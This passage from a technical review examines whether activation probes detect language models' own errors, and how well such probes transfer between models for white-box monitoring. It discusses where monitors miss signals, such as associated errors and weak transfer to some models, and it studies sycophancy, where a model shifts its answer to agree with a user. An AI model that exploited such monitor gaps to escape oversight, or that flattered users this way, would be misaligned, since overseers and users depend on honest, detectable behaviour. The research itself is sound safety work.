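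Kazei ran a related control on the models' own answers, using three categories of question, which the models answered correctly 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5% of the time. A baseline given the category could already estimate fairly well whether an answer was right. Across all questions, the activation probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline. Within one category it was 3.0 points more accurate, and within another it was 2.5 points less accurate. The results varied by 3 to 6 points between parts of the data, so none of these differences is clear.

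Kazei's Llama 3.2 3B probe, by contrast, beat a baseline using the question text by at least 21 points on PopQA. The size of the lead depends on the model, the questions and what the baseline includes. A category label based on difficulty is a much stronger baseline than the words of a question.

### Confidence already visible in the output

A signal in the activations may also repeat information in the model's output probabilities. In the 26-model study of Wikipedia text, controlling mainly for output confidence removed 60% of the average probe's correlation with the model's loss. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) studied errors in answers rather than in token predictions. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, they built a much stronger baseline and measured how much activations add to it.

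Their baseline combines the answer's identity, format and text, the prompt, and a set of confidence measures that includes token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. One was multiple choice, and the other asked the model for the official identifier of an attack technique or software weakness. In the second task, an answer counted as an error if it included an identifier that does not exist. A real but wrong identifier did not count as an error, so the task tests whether the model invents identifiers more than whether it answers correctly.

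The last column applies Garg's calculation to these results, with the output baseline as the floor and an AUROC of 1 as the ceiling.

| Model and task | Output baseline | Activations alone | Both | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 14% |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 24% |

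The activation probes score highest on identifiers, above 0.9 on their own, but they add only 0.002 to 0.004 to the output baseline because it is already nearly perfect there. In Qwen, a classifier given only the identifier the model wrote reached an AUROC of 0.983. The same identifiers could appear in both training and test questions, so the classifier may have memorised which ones are fake.

Llama's larger gain on multiple choice came partly from an incomplete baseline. Llama usually explained its choice, but the baseline at first included only the selected option. When Li and colleagues added the full response, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039, or 17% of the remaining distance. Qwen usually gave just a letter, and its gain barely changed. With the fuller baseline, activations recover 14% to 17% of the remaining distance in all four cases, although the gains in AUROC differ more than twentyfold.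 Activations seem to add a real but modest amount in both model families.

The gain also depends on the type of probe. For Qwen's multiple-choice answers, the linear probe added 0.029 to the baseline, while a small neural network added only 0.005, with a 95% interval that included zero. A weak gain in another model could therefore come from a poor choice of probe.

Activations can look much more useful when they are compared with a simpler output baseline. Armstrong and colleagues reported that selecting answers with their direction, which was fitted to 50 questions, was more accurate than selecting them by output probability. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy rose from 35.0% to 44.7% in Llama 3.2 1B, from 41.0% to 61.1% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and from 44.4% to 66.5% in Gemma 2 2B. They concluded that a model's activations contain more information about correctness than its output reflects.

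The comparison was biased towards the direction, however. The output score for each candidate answer was the probability of its words given the question, which tends to penalise long answers and unusual words even when the answer is right. The direction was also fitted using 50 labelled examples, whereas the output score used none. A fairer output score could narrow or even reverse the gap without any change in the activations. The results therefore support the claim that a signal exists more strongly than the claim that it is more informative than the output.

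The gains were largest on TruthfulQA, where answers chosen by output probability were right 29% to 40% of the time and answers chosen using directions fitted to TruthfulQA questions were right 72% to 81% of the time. This may be because a model trained on ordinary text tends to assign high probability to popular misconceptions. But a probe trained on labelled examples can also learn the style of right answers in this dataset, such as cautious denial. A text-only baseline would help separate these explanations and interpret the survey by Cho and colleagues, where the highest scores were also on TruthfulQA.

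In the same paper, a direction from "no answer" to "right answer" was several times more consistent across questions than one from "wrong answer" to "right answer". But in Gemma 2 2B, the first direction identified the right answer only 27.6% of the time, against 66.5% for the second. The first mostly captured whether an answer was present, so a pattern can be very regular in every model and still have little to do with correctness.

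### Errors that come from real associations

Probes may instead detect whether a model is recalling something, true or not. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may correctly write that Obama taught there and wrongly write that he was born there. Both answers come from the same learned association. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations differ between such correct and incorrect answers.

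They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 unfinished factual sentences and blocked attention from the subject's name to later tokens. They called a wrong answer an "associated" error if the blocking changed the output probabilities more than it did for the average right answer. The other errors were "unassociated", meaning the model had produced a plausible answer while making little use of the name. Llama gave 3,506 right answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. Mistral's numbers were similar.

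In Llama, methods based on activations and confidence separated unassociated errors from right answers with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but managed only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, and that correctness can be read from them only when errors come from a process other than recall.

The sorting method exaggerates the contrast somewhat. By definition, associated errors depend on the subject's name more than the average right answer does, so any detector that responds to this dependence will tend to rank associated errors above many right answers and unassociated errors below them. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their attention results partly follow from the labels, and point to a separate check that corrupted the activations at the subject and at the last token. The corruption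 again affected right answers and associated errors similarly, and affected both much more than unassociated errors.

Results were similar when the model was trained to refuse questions on which it would make one kind of error, while still answering those it got right. It learned to refuse 82% of the questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that led to associated ones. So even with examples of associated errors to learn from, it had difficulty telling them from right answers.

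This matters for comparing models because the mix of errors changes with the questions. For the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors, compared with 34% and 14% for the most-viewed. If a probe had an AUROC of 0.90 on unassociated errors and 0.60 on associated ones, its overall AUROC would be almost 0.90 for the least-viewed subjects and 0.81 for the most-viewed. A model that learned more facts about obscure people would mostly stop making the errors that are easy to detect. Similarly, the errors that remain in larger models are more often ones they repeat in every sample.

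The result does not rule out self-evaluation after an answer, because these activations occur while the model is producing it. At that stage, a model about to write "Chicago" may have nothing to compare it with. Once "Chicago" is in the text, the model could recall "Honolulu" and detect the conflict. The second-order account of Gemma and Qwen predicts that this sometimes happens. Sorting the errors in the Gemma and Qwen experiment by the same attention test would show whether the newline signal also misses associated errors.

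### Accuracy and consistency

A model can also give the same answer every time for a bad reason. The training experiment by Yax and colleagues separates this consistency from accuracy, using multiple-choice questions where both can be calculated exactly. Accuracy is the probability the model gives to the right option. Consistency measures how strongly the probabilities concentrate on any one option:

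consistency = 1 − H / ln(M)

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and ln(M) when all are equally likely. If a model gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88. A signal that tracks accuracy would be low for this answer, while one that tracks consistency would be high.

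Researchers took ten models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families and trained each one, together with a linear probe on its final activations, to predict the original model's accuracy before it answered. Before training, the models' stated estimates of their accuracy had an average correlation of 0.04 with their real accuracy. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 on topics left out of the training data. By themselves, these results seem to show that self-evaluation works in every family tested.

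But on medical and general science questions, the predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen 3.5 9B on medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Predictions were high for many questions on which the model reliably chose the same wrong option. They also never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options, although the model's real accuracy was lower on many questions. Across the ten models and the three versions of these datasets, the correlation with accuracy was on average 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency.

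Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with the same Qwen model's predictions correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues attribute this to kinds of calculation resembling one another much more than branches of medicine do. Accuracy tracking also appeared later in training than consistency tracking.

Ordinary probes may behave differently, but the result shows why a good AUROC on new topics is weak evidence that a probe detects errors. A competent model is usually right when it is consistent, so a probe that detects consistency will do well on most questions in most model families. Such a probe would also add little to a strong output baseline, because consistency can be calculated from the output probabilities. This fits the small gains that Li and colleagues found.

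### Which controls cover both Gemma and Qwen

The experiments by Kumaran and colleagues on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B are good evidence against some of these explanations. In both models, the newline probes predicted which errors the model would reject far better than a baseline of answer log-probability and stated confidence. Log-probability alone barely predicted this in either model, which is also a reason to doubt that the verdicts simply follow consistency.

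Unlike the probes in most of the studies above, these probes predict the model's verdict, which is its own decision. Kazei points out, in discussing refusals, that a model's activations have to encode a decision it is about to make, while correctness is a relation between an answer and the world that the model need not represent. It is therefore not surprising that probes add much more to the output when they predict verdicts than when they predict errors. It is harder to determine what the verdict is based on.

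The patching experiments address shared difficulty because the researchers hid the answer but left the question visible. Gemma then lost almost all of its error detection, which therefore cannot have depended on difficulty alone. Qwen kept more than half of its error detection, so difficulty could explain a large part of it, but not the part that returned when the researchers restored the newline.

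The more direct controls for difficulty cover only Gemma. One of the measures in the regression, the number of correct answers out of 20 samples, is a strong control for how much Gemma knows about a question, but it does not measure consistency. The count is zero whether Gemma gives the same wrong answer 20 times or 20 different wrong answers. The other measures in the regression may capture some of that difference.

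The nearly perpendicular weights of Gemma's verdict and knowledge probes add little to this. Their cosine similarity was 0.007, but two random directions in a space of 5,376 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.014 of zero. Perpendicular probes can even produce identical scores. This could happen if two numbers in the activation vector were always equal, and one probe used only the first while the other used only the second.

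Armstrong and colleagues found that in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, the directions for right answers to science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA had cosines below 0.15 with one another. Yet a direction fitted to the science questions also helped to choose answers in related subjects from the benchmark that the biology questions came from. Evidently, two nearly perpendicular directions can both help to recognise right answers.

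In Gemma, baselines that used only the text performed poorly, so wording is unlikely to explain the signal. But Gemma detected wrong answers written by GPT-4o more easily than its own, so the signal may reflect the correctness of whatever answer is in the prompt, without special access to how Gemma produces its own answers. Both results are for Gemma only.

The method of Ashuach and colleagues could test this in both models. Researchers would show Gemma's questions and answers to Qwen and train a probe on Qwen's activations at the newline to predict Gemma's verdicts. They would compare its predictions with those of a probe on Gemma's own activations, particularly for answers that the two models judge differently, and then repeat the test with the roles reversed. If neither model's own activations predicted its verdicts better than the other model's did, the newline signal would be better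 described as a general judgement of answers, which each model also applies to its own.

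## Whether a probe trained on one model works on another

In almost all experiments so far, researchers trained a separate probe for each model. In probe transfer, they instead train a probe on one model (the source) and apply it to another (the target) without retraining.

### Why copying the weights fails

Copying a probe's weights to another model usually fails, because the two models' activation vectors differ in length or in their axes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tested direct copying in both directions between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, with two kinds of label, the copied probes had an average AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing, while probes trained and tested on the same model averaged 0.97.

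Individual results ranged from 0.20 to 0.70, but even the extreme scores could be due to chance. When two classes of question form well-separated clusters, an arbitrary direction can rank most of one cluster above the other, and which cluster ranks higher is random. One good score from a probe copied to another model would therefore be weak evidence that the models share a readout.

### Describing examples by their angles to anchors

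Bakker and Louizos avoid the problem with relative representations, a method that Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023. It describes each example by its position relative to a fixed set of other examples, called anchors:

1. Choose the anchors, for example 300 questions from the training data.
2. Run both models on the anchors and store the activation vectors.
3. For each new question, measure the angle between its vector and each anchor's vector in the same model.
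4. Train the probe on these lists of 300 angles instead of on the activations.

For a question x and anchors a₁ to aₖ, the new description is:

r(x) = [s(h(x), h(a₁)), …, s(h(x), h(aₖ))]

s(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

Here h is the activation vector, ‖u‖ is the length of u, and s is the angle between two vectors. The list has the same length in every model, and its first entry always refers to the same anchor.

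Suppose there are three anchors and each vector has only two numbers, so it can be drawn as an arrow on a flat page. In the source model, the anchors point at 0°, 60° and 90°, and a new question points at 20°. Its angles to the anchors are 20°, 40° and 70°. The target model has the same arrangement turned by 45°, with the anchors at 45°, 105° and 135° and the question at 65°. The angles are still 20°, 40° and 70°, so a probe that subtracts the first angle from the third gives a score of 50 in both models.

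Real models are not exact rotations of each other, so the probe transfers only if questions close to a given anchor in one model also tend to be close to it in the other.

This version still needs a layer from each model, usually matched by relative depth. Bakker and Louizos's main version instead joins the vectors from all L layers into one long vector and measures the angles between these:

g(x) = [h₀(x), h₁(x), …, h_{L−1}(x)]

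For Llama 3.1 8B, g(x) has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, but the probe receives only 300 angles. The method does not require matching layers between models. One drawback is that layers whose vectors have larger magnitudes influence the angle more, because the method does not rescale the layers before joining them.

### Rotating a probe into another model's axes

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, convert the probe itself. They use Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that best lines up two sets of points:

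1. Run both models on 600 unlabelled sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and record the vector at the last token, 60% of the way through each model.
2. Subtract each model's average vector. Put the source's vectors in the rows of a matrix A and the target's in the rows of a matrix B.
3. Find the rotation R that brings the source's vectors closest to the target's. With the singular value decomposition BᵀA = UΣVᵀ, the answer is R = UVᵀ.
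4. Multiply the source probe's weights by R to get weights for the target: w_target = R w_source.

For example, suppose the best rotation is a quarter turn, which moves (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0). A probe with weights (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2). An activation of (3, 1) in the source model corresponds to (−1, 3) in the target model, and the score is 7 in both models.

When the models have different widths, R cannot preserve every direction. The 600 sentences also span at most 599 directions once their average is removed, and R discards any part of the probe outside those directions. Alpman and Altun estimate that this alone caps the cosine similarity between the rotated probe and the target model's own probe at 0.70 to 0.90, depending on the task.

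The rotation transferred probes better than ridge regression, which can stretch and shrink directions as well as rotate them. Over four tasks, the rotation had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.846 for ridge regression. This was despite ridge regression fitting the 600 sentences more closely, with an average cosine of 0.71 compared with 0.60 for the rotation. To reduce its error on ordinary sentences, ridge regression shrinks the directions in which those sentences vary little, and some of a probe's weight may lie in those directions.

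Depth also matters more for a transferred probe than for a native one, which is trained on the target model itself. When Alpman and Altun moved from 60% to 50% depth in both models, the scores of native probes for true and false answers fell from 0.873 to 0.808, while those of rotated probes fell from 0.824 to 0.667. A transferred probe could therefore score poorly because of the layers chosen, even if the two models share the signal.

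### What the transferred probes predict

Bakker and Louizos tested several labels, but only one concerns whether a model's own answer will be right. The table compares probes trained on each model's own angles with probes transferred from other models. For the transferred scores, Bakker and Louizos tested each candidate probe on the other source models and used the one that did best.

| Label (AUROC) | Probe trained on the target | Transferred probe |
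|---|---|---|
| Option the model will choose, six question sets | 0.996–1.000 | 0.983–0.999 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Correct option, MMLU general knowledge | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, SciQ | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Unsafe response, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe response, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| The model's own maths solution will be right | 0.818 | 0.780 |

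Predicting the correct option differs from self-evaluation because the label comes from the answer key and is the same for every model. The probe predicts "A" or "B" rather than whether the model is about to make a mistake. On easy questions, predicting the correct option is also nearly the same as predicting the model's choice. The six models chose the right option on 96% of the two-option SciQ questions, so a probe that detected only the choice would score about 0.96.

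The maths label does depend on the model, because Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 3 12B each wrote their own solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. The probe used activations averaged over the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the final answer would be right. The transferred probes scored 0.780, keeping 88% of the native probes' advantage over guessing. Without the selection step, the average over all pairs of models was 0.752.

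The loss is larger at a strict threshold. When the threshold allowed 10% of failed solutions to pass as successful, the native probes identified 49% of the successful ones and the transferred probes 39%. When the dataset also changed, from MATH to GSM8K, the transferred probes scored 0.705.

These results show that a probe's predictions of success can transfer between models from four developers. However, the probe may be detecting how hard a problem is rather than each model's evaluation of its own work, because problems that are hard for one model are often hard for the others. Alpman and Altun trained probes to tell hard MATH problems from easy ones before the model wrote anything. These scored 0.776 after rotation and 0.787 natively, so difficulty alone transfers with very little loss. Testing the maths probes on problems that only one of two models solves, as Ashuach and colleagues did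 with separately trained probes, would help separate difficulty from self-evaluation.

### A signal that exists but does not transfer

Bakker and Louizos also applied the maths probes to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was not among the four source models. The AUROC was 0.524, close to chance. A probe trained on GPT-OSS's own labels reached 0.787, so the model's activations predict whether it will succeed, but the probes from the other models do not work on them.

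GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only some of its subnetworks. Bakker and Louizos suggest that this may contribute to the failure, although they cannot separate its effect from that of other differences in design and training.

The text the probes read could also explain the poor transfer to GPT-OSS. Probes for the correct option, which read the end of nearly the same prompt in every model, averaged 0.944 after transfer to GPT-OSS. The maths probes read text that each model writes, and GPT-OSS reasons before it answers, so its first 128 tokens may differ from the start of an ordinary solution. The safety probes also read generated text and transferred poorly to GPT-OSS, with AUROCs of 0.575 and 0.669, compared with 0.852 and 0.731 for native probes. Probing GPT-OSS's activations on a solution written by another model would show how much of the failure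 comes from the text.

### Transfer into less accurate models

Probes trained on the correct-option label transfer better to more accurate target models. Across 36 combinations of target model and question set, the rank correlation between the target's accuracy and the average AUROC of the probes transferred to it was 0.98. Transfer was worst for Llama 3.2 3B on TruthfulQA, where the model chose the correct option out of two 55.8% of the time. Probes from the other five models had an average AUROC of 0.464, although the model's own probe still worked well.

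Three Llama models of different sizes show the same pattern on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Each row shows the model the probe was trained on, and each column shows the model it was tested on.

| Source (AUROC) | Tested on 1B | Tested on 8B | Tested on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

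A probe trained on the 1B model works almost as well on the 70B model as the 70B model's own probe, and much better than it does on the 1B model itself. The 70B model's probe, however, fails on the 1B model.

Bakker and Louizos suggest that a small model's probe relies on features that larger models also have, while a large model's probe relies on finer distinctions that the small model lacks or encodes differently. Another possibility is that native probes, which are tested on the model they were trained on, partly use features specific to that model. When Bakker and Louizos shortened the prompt, native probes lost 0.081 on average, while transferred probes changed by 0.011. If the features that models share are weak in a small model, its native probe could still do well when a transferred one fails.

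A simpler explanation is that the transferred probe mostly detects which option the target model favours. That choice is easy to read in every model, so the probe's score would rise with the target's accuracy, from close to chance when the model is nearly guessing to close to 1 when it is nearly always right. This would also explain why the 1B model's probe does better on the 70B model. Researchers could test this explanation on only the questions that the target gets wrong, where a probe that follows the model's choice would score the wrong option higher.

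The same link may not hold for probes that predict a model's own success. Bakker and Louizos left out several models that wrote too few correct MATH solutions to train and test a probe on. Whether these probes transfer to weak models is largely untested.

Bakker and Louizos directly compared the effects of family and size only for the safety labels, where both mattered less than the particular pair of models. Transfer averaged 0.849 within a family and 0.808 between families, and it averaged 0.814 whether or not the models were similar in size. The direction of transfer mattered more. Mistral 7B's probe averaged 0.664 on other models, while other models' probes averaged 0.844 on Mistral.

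### Properties of the prompt and behaviour of the model

Alpman and Altun found that transfer works best when the label depends only on the text. Across 30 ordered pairs from six Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo models, rotated probes for harmful requests and for the difficulty of maths problems scored within about 0.01 of probes trained on the target model itself.

They found weaker transfer for sycophancy, a label that depends on the model's behaviour. Sycophancy here means that a model changes its answer to agree with the view a user has stated. The AUROC fell from 0.82 natively to 0.62 after rotation with logistic regression probes, and from 0.78 to 0.71 with probes based on the difference between two averages.

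Two models may give in to the user on different prompts, so a probe that predicts the source's behaviour perfectly can still be wrong about the target. Alpman and Altun separated this disagreement between labels from a loss in the direction itself by comparing four scores. These are the results for the difference-of-averages probes:

| Test (AUROC) | All 300 prompts | Prompts where the user contradicted both models |
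|---|---|---|
| Source's probe and activations, source's behaviour | 0.781 | 0.913 |
| Source's probe and activations, target's behaviour | 0.758 | 0.800 |
| Rotated probe on target's activations, target's behaviour | 0.707 | 0.798 |
| Target's own probe and activations, target's behaviour | 0.781 | 0.913 |

The first and last rows match because each model serves as source and target equally often. The fall from the first row to the second measures label disagreement, and the fall from the second to the third measures the loss of direction. Disagreement accounts for 31% of the total loss on all prompts and 98% on prompts where the user contradicted both models, and direction accounts for the rest. For logistic regression, disagreement accounts for 64% on all prompts and about half on the smaller set. The exact split is uncertain because there are only four models and 32 underlying claims.

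Alpman and Altun conclude from the 98% that almost nothing went wrong with the direction on the smaller set. That is generous to the rotated probe, which reads the target's own activations and so could in principle predict the target's behaviour better than the source's activations do. It scored 0.798, compared with 0.800 from the source's activations and 0.913 from the target's own probe. The rotated probe seems to have detected what makes a prompt likely to sway both models and missed what was specific to the target.

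Whether a model answers correctly depends on the model as well as the question. A probe transferred from one model to another could therefore predict the errors both models make but miss those only the target model makes. If the models agree on most questions, the probe's average AUROC could still be high despite these misses.

### Conflicting results on the two methods

Bakker and Louizos report strong transfer with relative representations, but Alpman and Altun found that the rotation did much better. In their comparison, logistic regression probes had a median AUROC of 0.820 with the rotation and 0.712 with all-layer relative representations. With difference-of-averages probes, the scores were 0.878 and 0.706. The two papers used the methods under different conditions:

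| | Bakker and Louizos | Alpman and Altun |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 300 or 600 examples from the task's own training data | 600 SQuAD sentences for both methods |
| Source of the probe | Best candidate on other labelled models; average also reported | Every source model, summarised by the median pair |
| Activations | End of the prompt, or averages over generated text | End of the prompt |
| Labels | Chosen option, correct option, unsafe responses, success in maths | Harmful requests, unsafe prompts and safe lookalikes, true answers, difficulty in maths |

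The anchors are probably the most important difference. In relative representations, the probe receives only the angles to the anchors, so anchors unrelated to the task may leave out information it needs. The rotation uses anchors only to line up the axes, but it also benefits from relevant ones. When Alpman and Altun replaced the SQuAD sentences with unlabelled text similar to the task, rotated probes for true answers improved from 0.806 to 0.857.

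Alpman and Altun's version of relative representations worked well within a single model, at 0.75 to 0.98, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain the gap. Rescaling the layers before joining them raised transfer only to 0.735. The comparison is good evidence that the rotation works better when the anchors are neutral text. A more general comparison would need to give both methods anchors from the task. It would also need a label for whether the model itself succeeded, because their maths label describes the problem instead.

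Both papers also improved transfer by using several source models. Averaging the rotated probes from other families closed 38% to 46% of the gap to native probes on three tasks. For true answers, for example, the AUROC rose from 0.808 to 0.821, compared with 0.865 for native probes. Averaging probably cancels some of each source model's peculiarities.

Transferring a probe can have little practical advantage if labels are available. A rotated probe for true answers was about as good as a native probe trained on 21 labelled examples, and one for maths difficulty matched a native probe trained on 57. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original labelled texts are still available.

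### Reading a signal and steering with it

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used a label closer to self-evaluation. They gave 4,000 PopQA questions to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B and collected six answers per question from each model. A question counted as "unknown" to a model if none of its six answers was correct. The probe predicted this label from the end of the question, before the model answered.

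Sadeghi and Becker connected the models with ridge regression maps fitted to 12,800 neutral texts. To use a source probe on a target, they translate the target's activations back into the source's axes and score them there. If M is the map from target to source, this gives:

w_source · (M h_target) = (Mᵀ w_source) · h_target

If M maps the target model's activations to the source model's, the transferred probe is Mᵀ w_source. A steering vector is added to the target's activations, so it must instead be mapped from source to target. If the map is a pure rotation, both methods give the same vector.

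Transferred probes for "unknown" kept 89% to 96% of the native probes' advantage over guessing, compared with 81% to 91% for the truth of statements and the sentiment of reviews. A label based on behaviour can therefore transfer well. The models agreed moderately on which questions were unknown, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the sycophancy test, kappa was 0.53 on all prompts and 0.26 on those where the user contradicted both models. This lower agreement may help explain the weaker transfer in that test.

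The "unknown" probe may largely predict whether a model will decline to answer, since "I don't know" was the model's main reply to 68% to 92% of the unknown questions. Earlier results suggest that probes detect a model's decisions, such as refusing, more easily than whether its answers are correct. A probe trained only on attempted answers would better test whether models share a signal of their own errors.

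Steering transferred less reliably. For truth and sentiment, transferred steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, and they kept a smaller share than the probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons. For "unknown", on questions where the model's wrong answers were inconsistent, they produced 30% to 79% of the increase in abstentions that the target's own vectors produced. Some of this loss may come from the maps, which fitted the test material less well than they fitted the neutral texts. Nine of the 12 comparisons for truth and sentiment were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. Even so, a probe's success on a second model is not good evidence that the same direction affects that model's behaviour.

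Model stitching tests more directly whether models are compatible. As Bakker and Louizos describe it, a text passes through the early layers of one model, a small trained adapter converts the resulting activations, and a second model's later layers produce the output. If the output is still good, the two models are compatible at that point. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used similar trained maps to move probes and steering vectors between models of different sizes. According to Sadeghi and Becker, the models in each pair came from the same family, and the paper tested probes and steering vectors on different pairs. The results therefore support transfer across sizes, but they don't show whether probes and steering vectors transfer across families or whether probes transfer better than steering vectors.
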